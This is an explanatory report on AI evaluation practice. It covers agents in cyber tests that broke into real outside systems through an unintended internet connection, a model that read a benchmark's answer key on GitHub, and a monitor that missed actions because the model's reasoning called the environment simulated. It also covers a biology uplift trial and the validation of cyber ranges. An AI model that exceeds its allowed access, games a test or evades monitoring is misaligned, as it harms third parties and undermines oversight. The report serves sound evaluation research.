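Other organisations had to do the same work. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. Irregular had to trace the fault across its customers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing the model.

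The companies' accounts differ on how many scenarios were involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, in which the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both could be right if Irregular means only the incident with the shared name, which is the focus of its post, and the open connection also affected other scenarios. A list of the affected runs, with the scenario and environment for each, would resolve the discrepancy.

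### What the open connection did to the scores

The companies' reports are mostly about harm to outside organisations, but an unintended internet connection also changes what a score means, because a model might pass a task by finding the answer online. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a separate case in which this happened. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a benchmark from AISI. The network rules blocked most of the web but allowed access to the code-hosting site GitHub so that the test machine could maintain its software. The benchmark was also on GitHub, and the model read the answer key instead of solving the task.

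Failures can be misleading too. In five of Anthropic's seven runs, the model turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its intended target. In the January incident, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally gave its target a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. It then tried eight times to abandon the task, but the setup didn't allow it. A grader that only checks for the secret string would count this as a failed attempt, although the task was impossible for much of the run.

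In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before a run that each task is solvable in principle. This check would not have caught the January fault, which arose during the run. Evaluators could catch such faults by also testing at the end of each failed run whether the target still responds.

The open connection can also lower a score, because a model that works on unrelated systems uses up part of its budget for the task. Each of the seven runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

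Even the runs with no visible problems are hard to interpret, because the models had internet access but had been told that they didn't. A real attacker has access and knows it. The scores therefore measure neither what a model can do offline nor what it can do when it is free to look things up. An evaluator who wants to know both has to run the tasks under each condition and report two scores.

Seven runs out of more than 141,000 would barely change an average, but those seven include only the runs in which a model broke into an outside system. If a model read a published solution, its score would be wrong even though nobody was harmed. Anthropic's August post mentions other misconfigurations that its models used in internal evaluations without compromising any outside system. A review of scores would have to include such cases, even though a review of security incidents can reasonably leave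 them out.

### What a run should leave behind

A commentary in SC Media suggests that customers ask their evaluator whether it could tell, months later, which of their runs had used a faulty configuration. To do so, the evaluator needs a dated record of every run. The table shows such a record for Task 17 in the invented evaluation of 40 cyber tasks. In this task, the model has to retrieve a secret string from the copied web server. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

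| Entry | Record for task 17, first attempt | What a reviewer can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Task and prompt | Task version 3; full text of the prompt, including "you have no internet access" | Whether a later correction to the task affects this run |
| Model snapshot | The exact dated version | Whether the developer released the same model that it tested |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters off; safety training still in place | Whether refusals could have lowered the score |
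| Harness | Version 2.3, with compaction on | Whether a known bug affected the run |
| Environment image | Digest of the files that make up the simulated network | Which other runs used the same copy |
| Network settings | Intended: no internet. Measured at the start: an outside address answered | Whether the model worked under the stated conditions |
| Tools | Command line and Python | Whether the model had what a real attacker would have |
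| Budget | One attempt; limit of 10 million tokens, of which it used 6.2 million | Whether the limit cut the run short |
| Grader | String-matching program, version 1.1; verdict "solved" | Whether a later fix would change the verdict |
| Exclusions | None on the day; any later change with its date, author and reason | Whether someone removed results after seeing them |
| Transcript | Location and digest | Whether the stored transcript is complete and unaltered |

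The safeguards entry should record filters, monitoring and safety training separately. In Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without the filters and monitoring that normally block misuse, but they had kept their safety training. A refusal could therefore still have lowered a score, and a reader could not tell this from a record that said only "safeguards off".

The network entry has to record the actual network access as well as what the evaluators intended. The prompts in all seven of Anthropic's runs stated that there was no internet access, so a record of the intended access alone would not have revealed the error. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. The harness can try to contact an outside address, but this simple check isn't enough. In Kimi K3's case, most of the web was blocked but GitHub was reachable, so testing an address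 on most other sites would have missed the problem. A good record would also include the full network rules and a log of the connections made during the run.

Suppose a reviewer wants to know where a reported score of 12 came from. The reviewer traces the score to a list of 40 runs, and from there to the record for task 17, which counts as solved. The transcript shows that the model found a published solution on the web, and the network entry shows how it could get there, so the reviewer can tell that this success is invalid.

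To trace forward, the reviewer starts with the fault and searches for every run that used the same environment image. The reviewer finds nine of the 40, of which the model solved four and failed five. The reviewer also finds runs from the previous spring, when the developer tested an older model on the same image, so any claim about how much the new model has improved on the old one is also in doubt.

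If all nine transcripts still exist, the reviewer can read them to find out which results the connection changed. If the transcripts are gone but the other entries remain, the reviewer can still calculate a range for the true score. It runs from 8, if all four affected successes are invalid, to 17, if the model would have solved all five affected tasks that it failed. The whole range is below the threshold of 20, so the conclusion that the model did not reach it still holds, although the upper figure is above a warning level of 15. If nobody recorded which runs used which image, all 40 results are suspect and the evaluators have to start again.

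The SC Media commentary describes how this information gets lost. Logs expire, someone changes a configuration without recording which jobs used it, or the team that runs the tests never sees the version numbers kept by the team that maintains the harness. The commentary recommends that contracts require evaluators to tell a customer about any serious fault in infrastructure the customer's runs used, even if another customer's test revealed it. On request, evaluators would also have to check which of the customer's past runs the fault could have affected.

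Searching transcripts is a poor substitute for organised records. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says that the logs of a cyber evaluation contain many attacks by design. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have produced about 1,400 false alarms alongside the six real cases.

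A model's reasoning can also keep a monitor from flagging its actions. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on Claude Mythos 5's transcript from one of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A record of network connections does not depend on the model's account of what it is doing.

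### Why the task is in the set

A run record starts with the task, so it leaves out the earlier reasons for including it. Irregular describes these reasons for the scenario with the shared name. The threat was a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database. Irregular and its partners had identified this as an important risk, and they derived from it a sequence of steps for the model: explore the company's systems, find and use private keys, gather information about the target, extract the data, and try to avoid detection.

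For task 17, the chain would start with the small criminal group, continue through the part of the construct that concerns weaknesses in ordinary business software to the flawed web server, and end with the reason for setting the threshold at 20.

The evaluators can trace these links in both directions, too. If they learn that companies have stopped using that type of server, they can find every task that depends on it and check whether the threshold still makes sense. They can also count the tasks that test each part of the construct. If 34 of the 40 tasks involve breaking into a first machine and only 6 involve moving on to others, a model could reach the threshold without moving beyond the first. A task that nobody can connect to the threat should probably not be in the set.

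The links need dates because conditions outside a test change. Irregular had checked that its fictional company's name was free, but it missed the little-known real domain. Even a careful check would eventually go out of date, since people keep registering new domains. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run.

### Tracing a result is different from reproducing it

Evaluators can have either traceability or reproducibility (consistent results under the same conditions) without the other. One model in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model that the company doesn't plan to release. Anthropic can trace exactly what that model did, but outsiders can't repeat the run without special access.

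A result can also be reproducible but wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same unintended target in four runs of one evaluation. Someone could find the fault common to all four by tracing the runs back to the network settings and the shared name, but not by repeating the test.

Even with perfect records, evaluators can't expect a rerun to match the original exactly, because a model's output varies. Suppose that in the invented evaluation the model always solves 8 of the 40 tasks, has a 20% chance of solving each of another 20, and never solves the remaining 12. Its expected score is 8 + 20 × 0.2 = 12. If the chances are independent, only about 22% of reruns will score exactly 12, while about 96% will score between 9 and 15, so a rerun that scores 10 is consistent with a first result of 12. Rerunning just one of the 20 uncertain tasks tells evaluators even less, because after a genuine success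 the model would still fail on four reruns out of five, on average.

Replication is also harder when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer may withdraw it or update it under the same product name. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent replication requires stable access to the same model even after newer versions have replaced it. If a run used the live internet, evaluators would also need the web to be unchanged, but pages disappear and organisations repair their servers. The best evaluators can do is save the responses that the model received.

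Investigators who have both the transcript and the original model can restart a run partway through and change the evidence the model sees. Anthropic did this with the incident transcripts to see whether its models would act differently, and the results led it to revise its interretation. In July, it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September, it thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. The transcripts had not changed, but they record what a model wrote, which may not reflect why it acted.

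A complete record also can't show that a task was worth running. OpenAI could trace every failure on SWE-bench's pylint task to an exact model, prompt and test, and the test would still reject correct solutions. Design review should find such faults, and traceability then makes them easier to correct.

### What outsiders can see

Most readers of an evaluation never see the run records and must rely on the developer's published report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for what such reports should contain when they cover benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. Twenty-three experts advised on the standard.

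Much of its checklist matches the run record. A report should give the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and the grading method, including how far human graders agreed. It should also explain the threat and state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which covers some of the earlier links.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. For its report on o3, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change could easily have compared the score with results on the original version.

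The standard assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation, so a poor test with a thorough report would do well. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the model, the harness or the tasks may be private. They think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cyber evaluations. The extension would need to cover network settings, which the checklist omits because they matter much less when a model is answering biology questions.

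Outside evaluators see more than readers do, but their access varies widely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the differences explicit. They believe these levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't define the standards concretely.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the EU Code | When it might be suitable |
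|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sends prompts and sees outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind each output | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Sees all internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

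Information matters more than access to the model when tracing a past result. An evaluator with full control of a model's weights could run excellent new tests but could not learn from the weights whether last month's test environment had an open connection. It would need the developer's records and time to read them. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Irregular says it usually has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours.

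METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of access can differ, even between the same two organisations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers could check whether the report's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but they could not trace that evidence back to the runs. For the cyber incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let its own employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. It helped even before METR reached any conclusions, because Anthropic found the missed transcripts while preparing to hand over its records.

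Regulators may need to look back much further. Signatories of the EU's Code promise to keep their documentation, including descriptions of their evaluations and the results, for at least ten years. Anthropic discovered its January incident about seven months later, and a fault in a widely used environment could easily stay hidden for longer. But a written description contains much less than a transcript, and may not be enough to trace a fault its writers didn't know about. Storing the transcripts should not be a serious obstacle. If they averaged one megabyte each, all 481 million that Anthropic scanned would fill about 480 terabytes, which is modest for a company that trains AI models.

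### How much to publish

Publishing everything would make results easier to check, but some of the material is dangerous. A biology task with a model answer might help someone make a weapon. The transcript of a successful cyberattack might help someone repeat the attack, and the transcript could also expose the victims. For that reason, Anthropic published only one transcript from its incidents, with light redactions.

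Publication also makes the tasks less useful by exposing them to contamination, as Kimi K3's case shows.

These hazards come mostly from the tasks, solutions and transcripts. Someone who wants to build a weapon gains little from knowing the token budget, the grader's version or the number of excluded runs. A developer with good reasons to keep its tasks secret can therefore still publish most of the run record. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret task files before testing. An auditor who later received the files could use the hash to confirm that the developer had not replaced or removed any tasks after seeing the results.

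McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give details too sensitive to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in the public report. Sharing these details risks leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deep access might expose secrets by accident or misuse a model that has no safeguards, though they think technical controls and confidentiality agreements can probably contain these risks. Attackers also target evaluators. In May 2026, METR saw attackers systematically probing its public systems and trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake.

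The third party's statement is also weaker evidence if the developer can suppress it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers report that none of their conclusions changed during its checks. But when a developer has a veto, readers of a favourable review can't tell whether the developer blocked an unfavourable one.

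## Real-world validity: a laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

Developers test what their models know about biology mainly with written questions and computer exercises, which they can repeat for every new model. They are concerned that someone with little training might use a model's help to produce a dangerous virus in a laboratory. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a separate outcome that people care about. A university's entrance exam has it if applicants with high scores go on to get good degrees. For a test of a model's biology knowledge, the outcome is what a person can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

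Human uplift studies measure that outcome more directly. Researchers let some participants use an AI model, give the others only the internet, and compare the two groups. The early studies asked for written work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. Studies of hands-on work were rare, and mostly small or short, until *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 people.

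### The trial

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. A program then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

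The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, so the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success, because they had supplied too little starting material for the original target.

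The table shows the share of each group that succeeded. The figures come from the paper and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
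| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse. The one-sided P-value was 0.759, so if AI help made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

None of the differences on single tasks was significant either, although the difference in growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive at best, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

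Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model gives each task its own difficulty and each participant a skill level. It also assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. It estimates that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and much of the information must come from measuring liquids and growing cells, the only tasks at which most people succeeded.

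The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. These results depend on one another, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

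### What size of effect the trial could detect

Power is the probability that an experiment finds a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. If power is low, a negative result provides little evidence, just as it does in an evaluation with low sensitivity.

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group give 90% power. The tasks were much harder than expected. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and at that rate the same number of people gives far less power.

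Suppose the true success rate is 6.6% without AI and p with it. With 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(0.066 × 0.934 + p(1 − p)) / 76]

For the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). If p is 22%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, and 2.8 times that is about 15.5 points, almost exactly the gap between 6.6% and 22%. AI help would therefore have to more than triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial actually used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives nearly the same answer. Testing in only one direction increases power, but the exact test is more conservative with small counts.

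Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes for a significant result. If 12 people in the AI group had succeeded (15.6%), their success rate would have been more than twice the internet group's, but the paper would still have reported no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%). The result would therefore be non-significant about 64% of the time if AI help doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if it had no effect. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should put the probability of no effect at only about 60% after seeing the non-significant result (95 / (95 + 64)). With the planned 90% power, that probability would have been about 90%.

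A trial would need roughly 1,500 people per group to detect an effect as small as the Bayesian estimate, a rise from 6.6% to about 9.4%.

The trial counts against very large effects, but how strongly depends on whether one compares the groups by difference or by ratio. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a gain of 15 percentage points or a ratio of 2.25. A 95% interval for the actual difference, by Newcombe's method, runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group, which excludes the predicted 15. But the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted 2.25. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. The trial can't show whether they also overestimated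 how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

### The same models on benchmarks

The novices had access to models that had already outscored experts on tests of related skills. One of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 322 written questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists who took it, even though they answered questions in their own specialities.

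Another is *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents that can write and run code. The agents must design pieces of DNA that fit together, disguise a DNA order to get it past a supplier's safety checks, and program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. For comparison, 9 to 13 biologists with a doctorate or similar experience attempted each task, with up to five hours per task. All eight models tested beat the median biologist on all three tasks, except when a model refused to answer.

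| Measure | Who did the work | Result with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | o3 alone | 43.8% | Virologists, 22.1% |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA pieces | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 96% | Biologists, 33% |
| ABC-Bench, programming a robot | Claude Opus 4 alone | 93% | Biologists, 20% |
| Trial, assembling DNA | Novices using these and other models | 16% | Novices using the internet, 18% |

ABC-Bench reports average scores with partial credit, while the trial counted only complete successes, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The comparisons within each study still differ sharply. On ABC-Bench, the models alone scored two to five times as high as experts, but in the trial they gave novices no visible advantage in assembling DNA.

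Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions, and a person passed any error messages back to it until the program ran. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. Novices in the trial could also use o4-mini, but their task was harder because they had to choose the ingredients and do the handling themselves. The robot experiment used a commercial kit with the manufacturer's instructions, and the person told the model where each ingredient was.

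Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, helps to separate these difficulties by comparing novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems done at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone than novices did using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on VCT, while the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%, so about half of the models' score was lost before any lab work.

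Zhang's ratio of 4.16 is for correct answers to problems, while the laboratory trial's 1.42 is for finished laboratory tasks, and the two studies used different people and different models. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study, so the gap between these two does not show that physical work cancels most of the benefit.

### How benchmark scores overstate practical help

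Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, so the model often starts with a clear account of the problem that a real user would have to provide. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

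Models can also score well by reproducing published material. On ABC-Bench, the models did best on the two tasks with well-documented methods and worst on evading safety checks, for which no published method exists. A model that can reproduce a standard procedure may still be unable to adapt it when something goes wrong. The format of a test can also inflate scores. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can eliminate implausible answers without knowing how to do the procedure.

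Beating experts on a benchmark can also overstate a model's skill in biology. The models' lead on ABC-Bench is probably due partly to programming skill, because the biologists had to write code for tasks they would normally do with a design program or by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the biologists' scores, and that earlier feedback might have raised them.

Some newer benchmarks are closer to everyday laboratory work. *LABBench2* (2026) replaces an older set of tests, parts of which models had nearly saturated, with more than 1,900 tasks that are more realistic and substantially harder. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has 149 tasks built from changes that scientists had made to published procedures. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These tasks may well predict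 practical help better, but realism alone doesn't establish predictive validity, which would require showing that people do better in a laboratory when they work with a higher-scoring model.

The 2025 trial can't show how well any benchmark predicts uplift, because participants switched freely between models and the trial gives only one laboratory result for the mixture. To estimate this, researchers would need laboratory results for several models, or several generations of models, with clearly different benchmark scores.

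### Two readings of the trial

The trial can be read as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the danger. Models that outperformed virologists on benchmarks gave novices no clear advantage on the complete sequence of tasks. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Co-author Joe Torres told Hindustan Times that the results should temper concern about people with no scientific background. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial removed, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory with all the materials and practised the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish.

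On the other reading, the trial was too small and its models too old to settle much. Participants also could not ask another person for help, study the subject at home or continue after eight weeks, which made success less likely than it would be outside the trial. In a post for METR (2026), another of the trial's authors says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

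The results for single tasks don't fit the tacit-knowledge explanation very well. In the trial, AI helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA, though the differences are small enough to be partly chance. If practical skill were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with growing cells, which depends on careful handling and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. It should have helped more with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right pieces and method at a computer.

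In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer an explanation. They used laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what the AI group did in the DNA task. Of the 77 participants, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these as having requested the right ones, but many had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used a wrong combination. Only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 participants succeeded.

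The new count changes where people seem to have failed. On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%), which suggests that most failed at the bench. On the new count, 12 of 29 did (41%). More than half of the people who requested materials had already made mistakes in planning, and the transcripts show that the models often gave them incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. Their counts also cover only the AI group, so we can't tell from them whether the models' advice was worse than what the internet group found for itself.

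The distinction matters for forecasts because developers can correct a model's mistakes about DNA, but a model can't easily give someone steady hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both pieces come from SecureBio, the organisation behind VCT and ABC-Bench, which has an interest in showing that such benchmarks matter, but the counts from the notebooks are specific enough for other researchers to check.

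High benchmark scores in 2025 did not mean that many novices could complete this work with AI help, and converting the scores directly into a risk of attack would have overestimated that risk. But the trial can't rule out that AI help doubles a novice's chances of success, even with the models it tested. It also provides very little evidence about people with a biology degree, who can ask better questions and notice more of the wrong answers.

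### Evidence about newer models

Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for late 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but no results appear to be public yet. The existing evidence on 2026 models comes from less direct studies. Anthropic found that its Opus and Mythos models helped scientists with doctorates work much faster and write better procedures for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. But every procedure contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

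Anthropic could find this out without a laboratory because experts judged the procedures on paper. Paper review is cheaper and safer than carrying out the procedures, but it does not show whether the scientists would have noticed and corrected the errors as they worked.

Developers currently combine such studies with benchmarks mainly as a precaution. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. This is a reasonable way to use tests of knowledge. If thorough testing shows that a model lacks the knowledge a task requires, the model probably can't help a novice much. If it has the knowledge, the novice may still fail for other reasons, so a high score removes one reason to think the model is safe but doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

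*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a wider mix of evidence in OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2. In one test, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. The sample is small, but the results come from real laboratories and the model can't have seen them in training. In another test, GPT-6.2 Astra carries out several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation. OpenAI states that it doesn't yet have a threshold for what level of success on this test would be concerning. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards, and judged the model weak at combining known concepts into new ones. None of these tests measures how much the model helps a person working in a real laboratory.

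The METR post proposes a more systematic combination, in which researchers would run a large laboratory trial about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, while developers continued to run the benchmarks on every new model. Several trials would provide the paired trial and benchmark results needed to estimate predictive validity. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2. Staff were a bigger constraint than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year.

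However, trials will always lag behind the models. Four new frontier models appeared while the 2025 trial was running, and its results came out about six months after it ended. The post therefore recommends that developers build and test their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. It also limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse. If a trial finds a large effect, a developer can tighten the safeguards the same week on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

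## Evaluations and simulations: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range

To test whether a model could attack a company, evaluators build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and let the model attack it. The result is informative about real attacks only if the range resembles real networks and the score reflects the model's ability. Engineers have established methods for checking whether a simulation resembles the system it represents, but those methods are less help in checking whether the score reflects the model's ability.

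### How engineers validate a simulation

*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) discusses four activities. An invented example shows how they differ. A post office with one counter wants to predict how long customers will wait. On average, 10 customers arrive per hour and each takes 5 minutes to serve.

Data validation checks that the data behind the model are adequate and correct. Here, that means confirming that whoever recorded the arrivals had an accurate clock and covered ordinary weeks as well as the weeks before Christmas.

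Conceptual model validation checks that the model's assumptions are correct and that its structure is reasonable for the intended use. For example, someone modelling a queue assumes that customers arrive at random, that nobody gives up and leaves, and that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.

Computerised model verification checks that the program correctly implements those assumptions. For a queue this simple, there is a formula for the average wait:

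W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2

S is the average service time and ρ is the share of time the clerk is busy, here 50 minutes in every 60. The last term, c, is the standard deviation of the service times divided by their average, which equals 1 for an exponential distribution. The formula gives 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 minutes. If the program also gives about 25 minutes, it is probably free of serious bugs.

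Operational validation compares the program's output with the referent, meaning the real system or data from it. Suppose the measured average wait is only 15 minutes. The program is correct, but the assumption that c is 1 is wrong. The clerk's records show that service times have a standard deviation of about 2.2 minutes, so c is 0.44 and the formula gives 14.9 minutes. Because the modeller made this correction after seeing the first set of waiting times, they should compare the corrected model with times from a different week. Sargent describes model development as iterative for this reason, with several versions before a valid one.

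How accurate the model must be depends on its purpose. If the post office would hire a second clerk only when the average wait exceeded 30 minutes, even the uncorrected model would lead to the right decision. If the limit were 20 minutes, the model would lead the post office to hire a clerk it didn't need.

A model can also be valid under some conditions and invalid under others. At 11.5 customers per hour, the corrected model predicts an average wait of about 69 minutes. Many real customers would leave long before that, but the model assumes that nobody does. Sargent concludes more generally that one failed comparison shows that a model is invalid, while many successful ones don't guarantee that it is valid everywhere it might be used.

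The US Defense Department relies heavily on simulations and uses three terms for checking them: verification, validation and accreditation. Verification and validation mean much the same as they do for an evaluation pipeline. *A Family of Simulation Criteria to Guide DEVS Models Validation* (Hollmann, Cristiá and Frydman, 2014) quotes the department's definition of validation, which concerns how accurately a model represents the real world, given its intended uses. Accreditation is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Managers might accredit the post office model for planning an ordinary week but not for planning December.

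### The Last Ones and the ranges that followed

AISI describes its cyber ranges as simulated networks, built by experts, in which machines, services and weaknesses form a chain of attack. The 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains what ranges add to puzzles in which a model looks for a hidden string of characters. On a range, an agent may have to backtrack, or use something it learned in one part of the network to get into another.

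The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones for scoring. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

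In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. Both posts also covered Cooling Tower, a second range focused on technology that controls industrial equipment.

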